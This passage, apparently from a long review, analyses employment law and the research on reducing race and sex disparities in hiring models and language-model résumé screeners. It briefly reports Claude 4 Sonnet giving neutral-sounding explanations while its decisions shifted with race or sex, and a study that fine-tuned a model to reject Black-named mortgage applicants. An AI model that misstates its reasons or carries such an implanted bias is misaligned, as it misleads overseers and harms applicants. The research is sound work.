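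This is hard to reconcile with Bent's concession that New Haven could have changed its exam weights to 30/70 before announcing them, if the new weights were equally valid and likely to have less disparate impact. He accepts that change because the weights would have applied to everyone, but a model trained on reweighted records also applies one set of learned weights to everyone. Bent could reply that the builder used individuals' race to calculate those weights, whereas the city would only have compared two options by their likely results. But the calculation uses the race of past applicants, not of the person suing.

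### Affirmative action or no discrimination at all

After finding an initial case of discrimination, Bent looked for a justification but doubted that the employer could meet the strong-basis test. A model trained to predict good performance is arguably job-related by design, which would defeat a disparate-impact claim. A constrained model that predicts less accurately also may not count as an equally valid alternative. Both points depend on a sound target variable, so they have little force for a model that predicts only recruiters' past decisions.

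Bent also doubted that the design passage in *Ricci* could justify a constraint by itself. He preferred to defend it as voluntary affirmative action under *Weber* and *Johnson*, which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. had held in *Shea v. Kerry* (2015) that *Ricci* did not overrule. The main obstacle is that this defence requires a manifest imbalance in the employer's existing workforce. Bent proposed relaxing this condition while an employer is still designing its procedure. The employer could then act on evidence that would support the first step of a disparate-impact claim, without asking whether it would have a defence to that claim. A trial run that produced an adverse impact ratio of 0.6 might be enough. Once the procedure was in place, the employer would have to meet *Ricci*'s stricter test before undoing its results.

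The EEOC's affirmative action rules support this proposal, since they apply whether or not the employer has an arguable defence. But Bent presented it as a modification, or at least a clarification, of the Supreme Court's test, and lower courts might not feel free to make that change. Under the defence, an employer that required equal selection rates might also have to make the requirement temporary, and Bent thought employers should keep checking whether they still needed a constraint.

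Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang defended race-aware algorithms in government in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020). According to Kim's *Race-Aware Algorithms*, they thought that methods for making algorithms fairer seriously risk violating the Equal Protection Clause, and they looked for a defence in government-contract cases. Under those cases, a public body may use race to remedy its own past discrimination if it tailors the remedy narrowly. Ho and Xiang therefore urged technologists to measure specific forms of historical discrimination.

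Kim objected to both defences. Few public bodies could use Ho and Xiang's, because unequal outcomes alone do not prove that a body discriminated intentionally, and officials are unlikely to compile evidence that would expose them to lawsuits. An adjustment may also be unrelated to a body's past discrimination, as when a model's builder has too few reliable records from one group. Bent's defence would require employers to justify every race-aware adjustment, which Kim feared would discourage them from looking for bias.

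She would ask first whether an adjustment discriminates against anyone, and she relied on cases about recruitment. In *Duffy v. Wolle*, an employer advertised a job nationally to attract a more diverse pool of qualified applicants, then hired a woman. A man who wanted the job sued and lost. The federal appeals court held that having to compete against a larger number of qualified people is not a harm the law recognises, and there was no evidence that the employer had based its final choice on anything but qualifications.

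Kim treats many changes to training data in the same way. If supervisors consistently gave Black employees lower ratings than equally productive colleagues, a builder who removed those ratings would be conscious of race, but Kim argues that white applicants have no right to benefit from biased ratings. She argues that oversampling a racial minority does not create a suspect racial classification either, because the employer does not use race to decide about the rejected applicant or put "a mechanical thumb on the scale". She finds some support in a footnote to Justice Powell's opinion in *Bakke*, the Supreme Court's 1978 case on university admissions. Powell suggested that considering race only to correct established inaccuracies in predicting academic performance might not be a preference.

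Kim thinks it would probably be unlawful to select the same share of top scorers from each racial group or to transform scores by race. She calls the status of procedures that automatically retrain a model until the disparity disappears "quite uncertain". She considers a builder safer adjusting a model because of a problem with the data, such as an unreliable feature, than only to meet a numerical goal. She also rejects Bent's test of switching off the constraint, because there is no single correct model to compare with.

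Kim is right that the first question is whether the employer discriminated, since it needs a defence only if it did. Recruitment is also a good comparison for collecting more records, because the builder gathers information more widely and then scores everyone the same way. It is a weaker comparison for copying successful records, because the employer in *Duffy* did not change how it judged qualifications. A builder who copies one group's successful records changes how much each qualification counts in order to raise that group's scores.

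An employer can argue both theories. Kim accepts that it could fall back on affirmative action if a court found an adjustment discriminatory. But she and Bent both wrote before the Supreme Court's 2023 decision on college admissions, and affirmative action is the defence more vulnerable to a change in the Court's attitude.

### Comparing the Ricci design steps with training

Salem, Desai and Gupta (2022), in *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back*, directly compared training a screening algorithm with the New Haven exams. They argued that an employer designing such an algorithm could observe whom the algorithm selects over time and change its parameters, including during training, to get a more representative sample of qualified candidates. They called these steps analogous to the oversampling of minority firefighters, but said the employer should first have evidence that its current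 screening creates an unnecessary barrier. They also stressed that nobody can study for a screening algorithm as the firefighters studied for their exams.

Salem and colleagues did not individually consider the oversampling methods, which differ a good deal. The table compares each method with the closest thing that IOS, the company that wrote New Haven's exams, did or could have done.

| Step in training | Nearest step in New Haven | Main difference |
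|---|---|---|
| Collecting more records from group B | Asking a larger share of minority officers about the job | The officers described the job, while the records show who succeeded in the past |
| Copying group B's records at random | Counting each minority officer's questionnaire twice (there is no sign that IOS did this) | Copies add influence but no information |
| Copying only group B's successful records | None | The builder changes how often group B appears to have succeeded |
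| Synthesising successful records for group B | None, though inventing questionnaires would be similar | The builder also assumes that the invented people would have succeeded |
| Having a racially mixed team label the records | Putting one white, one Black and one Hispanic assessor on each oral exam panel | The assessors marked the candidates themselves, while the team judges past applicants or employees |

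Collecting more records is the closest match to what IOS did, because the builder and IOS both sought out real people whom an ordinary sample would have underrepresented. Mixed labelling is also a reasonable match, and it is further removed from the decision about any current applicant than IOS's panels were. But a builder who trains a model on recruiters' old decisions cannot choose who made them. If the labellers are employees, assigning the work by race could also raise a separate Title VII question that *Ricci* does not resolve.

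An objection to the whole comparison is that employers use a job analysis to decide what to measure, while training records determine how the model scores every applicant. The model described earlier, which uses only home district, shows this effect.

| Records the builder adds | Score for the east | Score for the west |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 49% |
| 200 random copies from group B | 34% | 48% |
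| 80 copies of group B's successes | 50% | 50% |

The table's figures hold if the copies have the same mix of districts as the records they come from. Random copying leaves the east, where most of group B lives, slightly worse off because it adds more of the recruiters' rejections of group B to the file. Copying only the successes removes the gap. Both methods change everyone's score, and copying only the successes helps people in group A who live in the east as much as their neighbours in group B.

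The objection is less decisive than it seems, because the content of an exam also affects everyone's score. A firefighter who is strong on tactics does better if the job analysis leads to more questions about tactics. A more important difference is that, after the oversampling, IOS's staff wrote the questions themselves and could explain how each one related to the job. A training procedure converts copied records into learned weights without any such explanation. The employer has to supply one another way, perhaps by showing that the old labels were wrong or that the original model made more mistakes about group B.

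The builder's purpose also matters. IOS could not have known which candidates would benefit if it asked more minority officers about the job. Similarly, a builder who collects more records does not know whether they will raise or lower group B's scores, whereas one who copies only successful records does so to raise them. *Ricci*'s language about a fair opportunity for everyone therefore supports wider collection much better than selective copying. Selective copying may still be lawful, but the comparison with New Haven would not be enough to defend it. The employer would need to follow Kim in arguing that it was correcting an error, or use Bent's affirmative action defence.

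### Bands instead of exact ranks

Salem and colleagues also proposed that employers not rank applicants against each other when their scores are too close to show who is better. Suppose three applicants score 82, 68 and 67, each score is accurate to within 3 points, and the employer can interview two people. A strict ranking selects the applicants with 82 and 68, but given the margin of error, the applicant with 67 may well be better than the one with 68. Under the proposal, the employer could draw lots between those two for the second interview. Mathematicians call such an incomplete ranking a partially ordered set.

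Courts have accepted similar forms of banding. In *Kirkland v. New York State Department of Correctional Services* (1983), the Second Circuit approved a plan that grouped candidates into zones based on the exam's likely measurement error. The court reasoned that small score differences are very weak evidence of candidates' relative merit, and that strict ranking was the main cause of the adverse impact.

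The more ambitious version of the proposal allows the margin of error to vary between groups, because a model is often less accurate for groups with few records in its training data. For example, the margin might be 2 points for group A and 6 points for group B.

| Applicant | Score | Range | Compared with a group A applicant on 80 (78–82) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 75 | 73–77 | Ranks lower |
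| Group B | 75 | 69–81 | Not ranked, so may draw lots |

Two people with the same score get different treatment because of their group. The wider margin can also hurt group B. A group B applicant who scores 80 has a range of 74–86, so they would no longer rank clearly above a group A applicant who scores 75.

Salem and colleagues acknowledge that the banding cases involved bands of equal width. They rely on those cases only where the employer may already use protected information, for example under a valid affirmative action plan. They suggest that a builder could instead group applicants by statistical similarity, without using race or sex. For a selection test, even a valid plan might not justify different margins by race, because of the ban on race norming. An employer that announces bands of equal width in advance is in a much safer legal position.

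### Section 703(l) and models that score résumés

Section 703(l) bans adjusting the results of "employment related tests" by race or sex. Bent concludes that the ban does not cover machine-learning models at all. He cites the wording of neighbouring sections and the Uniform Guidelines, which apply to "tests and other selection procedures" and so treat tests as only one kind of selection procedure. In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, Kim suggests more narrowly that a model might fall outside the ban if it relies on the kind of historical information found on a résumé rather than on responses to assigned tasks. By that reasoning, the ban would still cover a model that scores how applicants play a computer game or answer interview questions.

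Kim's distinction is easier to defend than Bent's, which might let an employer escape the ban by having a model mark its written exam. But Kim's is hard to apply to a product like the call-centre program, which combines questionnaire answers with data brokers' records. A court might not exempt even a model that uses only résumés. It could reason that a score that decides who gets an interview serves the same purpose as a test, and that Congress would not have wanted employers to adjust it by race.

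Whether a résumé model counts as a test may not matter much for changes made during training. Even if a court decides that it does, a builder who collected more records or reweighted old ones has not adjusted anyone's score, because no applicant had a score at the time, and the same cut-off can apply to everyone. A plaintiff would have to rely on the phrase "otherwise alter the results" and argue that the results include those the model would have produced without the change. That argument strains the word "alter", but the plaintiff could cite Judge Posner's statement about banding adopted for a racial purpose.

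Whether a model counts as a test could decide whether an employer may use group membership at prediction time. Bent discusses an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, in which a minority group steers its smart students towards maths and science while the majority steers its own towards finance. A model that knows each applicant's group can take this into account and predict better for both groups. If the model is a test, using group membership this way looks like weighting an exam differently by race, which Bent agrees is illegal. Kim argues that prediction-time use is not always disparate treatment, especially when a feature means different things in different groups. But that argument would not help the employer under section 703(l), which has no exception for more accurate predictions.

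### When "before" ends

The design passage in *Ricci* concerns what an employer may consider "before administering" a test. New Haven gave each exam once, so it was clear when that period ended. A screening model may score applicants every day, and its builder may retrain it every month, so each new version is introduced when some applicants have already been scored and others have not.

Kim infers from the passage that an employer may also consider how to redesign a test so that it is fair in the future. On this reading, "before" depends on the applicant, so a change made after January's applicants take the test still comes before the test for February's applicants. On Barocas and Selbst's reading, the "before" period would end for everyone on the first day the test is used. Bent's position sounds like theirs because he applies the stricter legal standard once an employer has established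 its procedure, but he takes that dividing line from *Brennan*, where the court was concerned with employers that throw out the results of an established procedure. Retraining a model for next month's applicants does not throw out anyone's result.

The difficult cases involve people who have already applied. If the employer uses the retrained model to rescore January's applicants and withdraws some of their interviews, it is doing much the same as New Haven did and would probably need a strong basis in evidence. Honouring the January results and using the retrained model only from February would be safer.

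The problem lasts longer for employers that keep scores on file for later vacancies. Bent notes that New Haven's exam results were meant to be used for promotions for two years, and infers that the city might not have been free to discard them after filling the first vacancies. By the same reasoning, an employer that tells applicants their scores will count for six months may have to honour them for that long, even if it has a better model after two months.

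Other applicants may not have received a score yet, so they have no result to lose. But the builder repeats the riskiest part of Nassau County's method if it tries several versions of the model on these applicants and picks one after comparing the results by race. The builder can avoid this by testing the versions on past applicants instead.

With rolling applications, there may be no gap between batches. The employer can still set a starting date for each version, record which version scored each applicant, and write down the reason for each change before using the new version. Those records would help the employer show that it changed the model for later applicants instead of reversing results it disliked. They could also hurt the employer if it had kept rejecting versions until one satisfied the four-fifths rule, a practice that Bent warned "could easily open the door to comparisons to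 quota systems".

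## 2018–2026: What vendors did and what experiments found

### Amazon's abandoned résumé tool

Amazon made the best-known attempt to repair a hiring model, and it failed. In 2014 the company started building programs to review job applicants' résumés and rate each applicant from one to five stars, according to *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report that relied on five people familiar with the work. The programs had learned from résumés submitted over more than ten years, mostly by men, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018). By 2015 Amazon knew the programs were not rating applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way.

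Amazon's hiring programs marked down résumés that contained the word "women's" and applicants from certain women's colleges, according to Goodman's *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* (American Civil Liberties Union). Amazon edited the programs to treat such terms as neutral. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* reports that the company abandoned the programs by early 2017 because it couldn't be sure they would not discriminate in other ways.

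Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), a reprint of the Reuters report, adds to this explanation that the technology was returning results almost at random. That made the tool hardly worth repairing, whatever its effect on women. These accounts also don't give selection rates from before and after the edit, so the case illustrates how a model can pick up proxies but doesn't establish how well removing them works.

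### What vendors claimed

In April 2019 Raghavan and colleagues looked for evidence of what other companies were doing. They started with 322 recruiting companies and kept the 18 that screened applicants with a predictive model and disclosed enough to study. They reviewed everything on those vendors' websites, including white papers and webinars, but had no access to the models.

Fifteen of the 18 vendors mentioned bias, sometimes only the bias of human recruiters. Seven discussed their own products' adverse impact or legal compliance, and three of these (HireVue, pymetrics and PredictiveHire) cited the four-fifths rule. PredictiveHire assured customers that "AI bias is testable, hence fixable." HireVue and pymetrics, which gave the most detail, tested a model for adverse impact, removed or reduced the weight of features closely correlated with the protected trait, and tested again. Both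 said this could greatly reduce adverse impact with little loss of accuracy.

Every vendor that made a concrete claim about removing bias meant equal selection rates. Raghavan and colleagues trace this to the law. A vendor that keeps the ratio of selection rates above 0.8 usually spares its customers the work of validating the model under the Uniform Guidelines. But a model can pass this four-fifths rule without being accurate. Choosing applicants at random would normally pass. A model could rank group A accurately and group B at random, advance 40% of each, and have a ratio of 1.

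Most of the vendors did not make clear on their websites whether or how they had validated their models. One company, Good&Co, published fairly rigorous studies of its personality measures, but nothing similar for the algorithm that used them to recommend candidates. Employers had reason to ask for such evidence. *Comparing the Validity & Fairness of Machine Learning to Regression* (Epistola, 2022) reports three studies using data on military trainees and employees. Machine learning did not predict behaviour or performance better than ordinary regression in any of them.

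Raghavan and colleagues also point out that the four-fifths rule assumes a yes-or-no decision, while many products rank or score applicants. A vendor has to pick a cut-off to calculate the ratio. If the employer later uses a stricter cut-off, the vendor's figure no longer applies.

### Oversampling in 9,702 models

Better evidence came from researchers who had applicants' records and could train models themselves. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues, 2023) used data on 2,501 applicants for US jobs in a service industry that mostly employs women. About 37% were white, 28% Black and 19% Hispanic. They had filled in a questionnaire with 16 scales, covering traits such as sociability and work ethic, and had recorded answers to five interview questions. Software transcribed the answers.

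The target variable was the organisation's decision to advance or reject each applicant. The organisation had advanced 60% of white applicants, 46% of Black applicants and 37% of Hispanic applicants, so the adverse impact ratios were 0.77 for Black applicants and 0.62 for Hispanic applicants.

The researchers changed these ratios in the training data to 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. They undersampled successful Black and Hispanic applicants to reach 0.6 and oversampled them to reach the higher values. At 1.4, Black and Hispanic applicants in the training data succeeded 40% more often than white applicants, whereas in the original data they had succeeded less often. For each ratio, the researchers tried both copies of real records and synthetic records made with SMOTE, each with and without making the three groups the same size. This produced 20 altered versions of the data, plus the original.

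They trained a model on each of the 21 versions with every combination of 11 algorithms and 14 sets of features. They did this three times, each time holding out a different third of the applicants, with their records unaltered, for testing. This produced 9,702 models.

The table gives results for the most accurate model of each type, the one an employer would be most likely to use. "Balanced" means that the researchers raised both ratios in the training data to 1. Each model advanced the top half of the test applicants.

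| Features | Training data | Accuracy | Black–white ratio | Hispanic–white ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Original | 60.2% | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Questionnaire | Balanced | 58.7% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Interview | Original | 69.6% | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Interview | Balanced | 69.7% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Both | Original | 70.6% | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Both | Balanced | 69.3% | 0.75 | 0.65 |

With both kinds of features, balancing raised the two ratios by 0.03 and 0.04 and lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. If 60% of white applicants advanced with or without balancing, it would advance about two more of every hundred Black applicants. The balanced model's ratio for Black applicants was still slightly below the 0.77 from the organisation's own staff.

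Going to 1.4 helped more, but the best models still fell just short of the four-fifths rule, even though the training data strongly favoured minority applicants. For the model with both kinds of features, the ratio of all non-white applicants to white applicants rose from 0.69 to 0.79, and accuracy fell by 2.7 points. For the best interview model, the ratio also rose to 0.79, and accuracy fell by only 0.6 points.

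The other choices mattered even less. Making the groups the same size typically added about 0.01 to the ratios, and synthetic records worked about as well as copies.

The better-looking averages over all the models are misleading, because a model treats groups more evenly the closer it comes to guessing. The average interview model trained on the original data had a Black–white ratio of 0.87, but it agreed with the organisation's decisions only 62.5% of the time. Rejecting everybody would have agreed 50.6% of the time.

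### Why balancing the data changed so little

Balancing a file removes the influence of a feature that matters only as a proxy for group, such as home district in the earlier example. It barely changes the influence of a feature that also predicts success within each group, such as experience. The small effects in the experiment suggest that most of the disparity came from features of the second kind. Recruiters seem to have rewarded certain answers from everyone, and those answers were less common among Black and Hispanic applicants. This does not prove that the answers mattered for the job, but it means an employer can't rely on balanced records to fix the problem and has to look at the features themselves.

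Hickman and colleagues warn that the effect could be even smaller in commercial models, which may use more features and tens of thousands of records. In their data, oversampling had more effect on the weak questionnaire models than on the stronger interview models. They also had no data on job performance, so "accuracy" here again means only agreement with past decisions.

The paper's supplement justifies the method by citing *Ricci* as establishing that adjustments for fairness are legal during test design. This overstates the ruling, because the passage was dictum and New Haven's exam company did nothing like copying successful minority records. An employer who used the method would take a real legal risk for a gain of 0.03 or 0.04.

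### Removing features compared with a penalty

Rottman and colleagues got much larger reductions by working on the features and the training procedure. All five worked for HireVue, the video interview vendor. They used interviews with 32,989 applicants for teaching jobs at one US organisation, which had hired 13,518 of them and rated their teaching. The model was trained to predict this single-item rating rather than a recruiter's decision. Its features were 15,517 individual words that an applicant might use and 768 numbers that a language model produced from the transcript.

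The unadjusted model's scores had a correlation of 0.56 with the ratings, which is high for a selection method. But Black applicants scored 0.62 standard deviations lower than white applicants on average, a larger gap than the 0.44 in the ratings.

The researchers tried two remedies on the same data. In the first, they removed features 100 at a time, up to 40 times. In the second, they kept every feature and added their penalty for unequal average scores. The table gives results for applicants they had kept out of training.

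| Adjustment | Correlation with ratings | Black–white gap in scores (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 features removed | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 4,000 features removed | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Penalty weight 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Penalty weight 1 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Penalty weight 100 | 0.48 | 0.05 |

The penalty was clearly better. With a weight of 1, it left a smaller gap and kept a higher correlation than removing 1,000 features did. This makes sense because a penalty can slightly reduce a feature's weight or raise another's to compensate, while removal is all or nothing. The result is awkward for the vendors in the 2019 survey, who described removing or down-weighting features.

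Most of the benefit came with little loss in the correlation. A penalty weight of 0.3 removed a third of the gap and lowered the correlation by 0.01, while increasing the weight from 30 to 100 brought almost no further benefit.

An employer that advances a smaller share of applicants would need a heavier penalty to satisfy the four-fifths rule. If scores follow bell curves with the same spread and half of the white applicants pass, a gap of 0.62 means an adverse impact ratio of about 0.54, and a gap of 0.24 means about 0.81. If only a tenth of white applicants pass, the ratio for a gap of 0.24 falls to about 0.64.

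These results deserve some caution because HireVue had a commercial interest in them and the interview transcripts are not public, although Rottman and colleagues published their code and offered the processed data on request. The platform's software also had to guess applicants' race from names and video thumbnails, with a reported accuracy of 87%. The data came from one employer, and the starting model was unusually predictive, so other employers may have less accuracy to lose.

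### The proof about differential prediction

As a side effect, both remedies increased how much a given score overstated the rating a Black teacher would receive. The overstatement was about 0.13 standard deviations in the unadjusted model and about 0.42 after the strongest adjustments. Industrial psychologists call this differential prediction and regard it as the main sign that a test is biased.

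Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*, argue that the problem is unavoidable. (This is a different team from the one that developed adversarial training, and one of its members worked for the vendor Modern Hire.) Their proof starts with an employer that wants the best possible performers but also requires a minimum adverse impact ratio. Without the second requirement, the employer should simply rank people by the performance it expects from them, given their features. With it, the employer should rank them by:

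expected performance given the features + λ × probability of belonging to the minority given the features

Here λ is a bonus for each minority applicant selected, set just high enough to reach the required ratio. The model isn't allowed to use minority status, so the best available method is to give each applicant the bonus multiplied by the probability that they belong to the minority.

In the example file, two-thirds of the applicants from the east of the city belong to group B (160 of 240), but only about 5% of those from the west do (40 of 760). If λ is 6 points, everyone from the east gets 4 extra points and everyone from the west gets about 0.3. Group B gains 3.3 points on average and group A gains 0.7. Nobody's expected performance has changed, so group B's scores are now too high relative to group A's. Zhang and colleagues prove that the minority's average bonus is always larger,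 unless the features carry no information about group membership.

The bonus goes to applicants whose characteristics resemble those of group B, and that can hurt actual members of the group. Suppose an applicant from group B lives in the west and has an expected performance of 70, while an applicant from group A lives in the east and has 67. After the adjustment they score 70.3 and 71, so the applicant from group A ranks higher. In one set of simulations, when the required ratio was 0.7 or higher, the adjustment excluded more than 20% of the minority applicants whom an unadjusted model would have selected. Short-haired women were hurt in the same way in Lipton and colleagues' simulation.

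The proof assumes a model flexible enough to learn the ideal ranking and a large training set drawn from the same population as the applicants. These favorable assumptions rule out a poor algorithm or too little data as the cause of the result. The proof also assumes that the unadjusted model does not meet the required ratio. If the model already meets it, λ is zero and there is no bonus.

Zhang and colleagues call differential prediction a "mathematical certainty" under such adjustments, which goes slightly beyond their theorem. The theorem proves that the average bonus differs between groups, and they use examples to explain how this leads to differential prediction as psychologists measure it. In one conclusive example, an adjustment gives both groups an average score of 50, but their average performance ratings are 3.0 and 2.6. A line that predicts ratings from scores has to pass through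 each group's averages to be right for that group, and no single line can predict both 3.0 and 2.6 from a score of 50.

The evidence on adjustments that only partly close the gap comes from simulation. Zhang and colleagues ran 4,320 simulations with five common predictors, including cognitive ability and a structured interview, and found statistically significant differential prediction in about 90% of them. Differential prediction was worst when the employer required equal selection rates and chose only a tenth of applicants. The correlation between scores and performance also fell. In one set of runs, it dropped from 0.48 to 0.37 as the required ratio of selection rates rose from 0.3 to 0.7. They found differential prediction again in data on entry-level applicants to a Fortune 500 company, where the groups' performance was nearly the same.

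### When the performance ratings are biased

All of this treats the ratings as correct, but often they aren't. Hickman and colleagues' 2024 review cites evidence that an applicant's race, sex, attractiveness or accent can influence the people who assess them. It also notes that automatic transcription is less accurate for Black speakers than for white speakers, so the features taken from a recorded interview may also be distorted.

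Suppose that two groups of teachers perform equally well, but supervisors rate group B 0.4 points lower. A model that gives both groups the same average score is then right. Anyone who checks it against the ratings will still find differential prediction, because the check uses those ratings as the measure of performance. Rottman and colleagues accept this, and say that more differential prediction is desirable if the gap in ratings comes from biased measurement.

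The formula in the proof supports them. If supervisors take c points off every rating in group B, a person's true expected performance is:

expected rating given the features + c × probability of belonging to group B given the features

This is the adjusted score, with c in place of λ. When the adjustment is the right size, the adjusted score is therefore the best estimate of merit available from the features and the biased ratings, rather than a departure from merit.

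An employer that raises λ until it reaches a ratio of 0.8 has sized the adjustment to satisfy the four-fifths rule, and there is no reason why that size should match the bias in its supervisors' ratings. The whole adjustment is an error if the supervisors were fair, and it may be too small if they were very unfair. The employer can find out by comparing the ratings with something supervisors don't control, such as sales or error rates. In Rottman and colleagues' data, the final overstatement of 0.42 was nearly equal to the original gap of 0.44 in the ratings, but they did not establish how much of that gap reflected teaching quality.

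An employer with evidence that its ratings were biased can use Kim's legal defence that it was correcting an error. If the employer lacks that evidence, a rejected applicant's expert could present the differential prediction as proof that the employer gave one group more credit than its performance justified.

### Language models that read résumés

An employer that uses a general-purpose language model rarely controls how the model was originally trained, but it can test the model's decisions, change the model's instructions, or sometimes alter the model itself. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared several language models with a model built for hiring. The language models classified résumés fairly well, but their outputs showed significant demographic bias.

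The direction of that bias has changed. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models with a method that economists have long used on human employers. For each of about 6,000 real job advertisements, they invented four pairs of candidates. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans. The model had to answer yes or no on whether to call each candidate.

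GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model and the oldest tested, selected candidates with white names more often. In 953 of the 24,024 pairs it selected only the white candidate, and in 443 only the Black candidate, a difference of 2.1 percentage points. A large field experiment with human recruiters at Fortune 500 companies had found a difference of 1.6 points. Of the 13 newer models, nine selected candidates with Black names more often, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference.

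Results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while 10 of the 12 newer models with results favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant preference on either test.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models safer first overcorrected the old bias and then came closer to neutral. The results for OpenAI's models fit that explanation, but the evidence of the old bias comes from a single 2023 model. The newest model tested dates from April 2026, so an employer using a later one has to run its own test.

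Tests of this kind also don't measure adverse impact. They show whether a model treats identical résumés alike, but résumés differ across real groups of applicants.

### Instructions, internal changes and fine-tuning

The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate, which worked well in early experiments. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that it stops working when the task looks more like real hiring. (Marks works at Anthropic, which makes one of the models they tested.) They gave models real résumés from information technology workers, with the names changed and one of four warnings against bias added. In a minimal version of the task, the differences between groups were close to zero.

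They then kept the warnings and added details an employer might naturally include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the open model Mistral Small went from a 2-point preference for Black candidates to an 11-point preference. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed preferences of 6 to 9 points. Whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The bias persisted when the researchers deleted the language about diversity from Meta's page.

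Small changes to the instructions had unpredictable effects. The bias disappeared when the researchers asked the commercial models to reason before answering, but it came back when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer that tests one set of instructions therefore can't assume the result holds for another.

Reading a model's explanations doesn't help detect bias either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the signal of race or sex changed, but its explanations always gave neutral-sounding reasons and never mentioned race or sex.

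Karvonen and Marks had more success with changes inside the model. As a language model reads, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers ran each model on invented examples and averaged its activations for white and Black candidates separately. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction in the activations that corresponds to race. They did the same for sex. When the model read a real résumé, they moved its activations along each direction to the midpoint between the groups:

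new activations = old activations − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

If Black candidates average 6 along this direction and white candidates average 2, every candidate ends up at 4. That leaves much less information about race that can affect the model's output.

In the four open models Karvonen and Marks tried, this method cut the differences in interview rates to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group from a historically Black college, which would remain after names were removed. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by only 0.1 to 1.1 points for three of the models, and by 3.7 points for the smallest, Gemma-3 12B. Karvonen and Marks also describe an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, which removed only about half of the bias and did not work well when the instructions were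 worded differently.

An employer needs access to the model's internals to do this, so it can't use the method on commercial models available only through a provider's service. But the method looks legally safer than a penalty. The builder uses race to find the direction, but the aim is to stop the model from using race, and every applicant gets the same treatment.

Removing a model's preference for Black names may also make the adverse impact ratio worse. Suppose a model advances 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.8, and 8 of those 40 percentage points come from a preference for Black names. Removing the preference lowers the Black applicants' rate to 32% and the ratio to 0.64. The employer has eliminated disparate treatment based on names but now has a larger disparate impact to justify.

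Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, can make the model more or less biased. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) examines the risk of increasing bias, using mortgage applications. In one experiment, the researchers used 500 pairs of applications to adjust 5,888 of a model's 12 billion learned weights, to try to make it reject applicants with Black names while treating those with white names as before. An employer that fine-tunes a hiring model on its recruiters' past decisions could introduce a similar bias by accident, and should test the model again afterwards.

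Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models at Work*, fine-tuned a language model for a different purpose, to rewrite job advertisements. They rewarded the model when a separate program that matches jobs to candidates produced a more diverse list. The team, which included staff from the recruitment software company Workable, tested the method on public data and on a real hiring platform. The method changes who is in the applicant pool without changing how individual applicants are scored. Of the methods that use language models, it is the closest to the wider advertising that the court accepted in *Duffy v. Wolle*, although a matching program that decides who hears about a job already does some of the screening.

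## 2020–2026: Choosing parameters and picking among equally accurate models

Adding a penalty or copying records changes a model for the sake of a group. But every builder also makes dozens of choices that have no obvious connection with race or sex and still affect who gets an interview. Since about 2020, lawyers and computer scientists have argued over whether an employer may, or even must, choose the options that produce the least disparity.

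### Why equally accurate models disagree

Predictive multiplicity occurs when several equally accurate models disagree about individual people. It arises because accuracy depends only on how many people a model misjudges, not on which people. If two models each misjudge 20 of 100 applicants, they may misjudge the same 20, or they may misjudge two separate sets of 20 and so disagree about 40 applicants.

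Chance alone can produce such disagreements. The builder splits the records at random into training and test data, and many training procedures also start from random weights. A different split or starting point leads to different learned weights, which can move an applicant near the cut-off across it. *Race-Aware Algorithms* cites an experiment by Emily Black and Matt Fredrikson in which removing one person from the training data changed the outcome for some other people with "surprising frequency". Choosing a different type of model or set of features is likely to change more outcomes.

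The amount of disagreement varies, though. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), which examines models that predict reoffending, reports that the number of good models is a poor guide to how much they disagree. The severity of multiplicity depends on how far the models' predictions overlap, and it may be much lower than worst-case calculations suggest.

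### Three models and three ratios

Suppose an employer once took on 1,000 trainees without screening them, so it knows how well each one did. Of the 800 from group A, 400 did well, and of the 200 from group B, 60 did well. The builder trains three models on other records and uses each one to pick the 460 most promising trainees. Each model correctly classifies 800 of the 1,000 trainees.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
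|---|---|---|---|
| Picked from group A | 398 | 388 | 379 |
| Picked from group B | 62 | 72 | 81 |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Mistakes about group A | 158 | 158 | 157 |
| Mistakes about group B | 42 | 42 | 43 |
| Good workers missed, group A | 80 of 400 (20%) | 85 of 400 (21%) | 89 of 400 (22%) |
| Good workers missed, group B | 20 of 60 (33%) | 15 of 60 (25%) | 11 of 60 (18%) |

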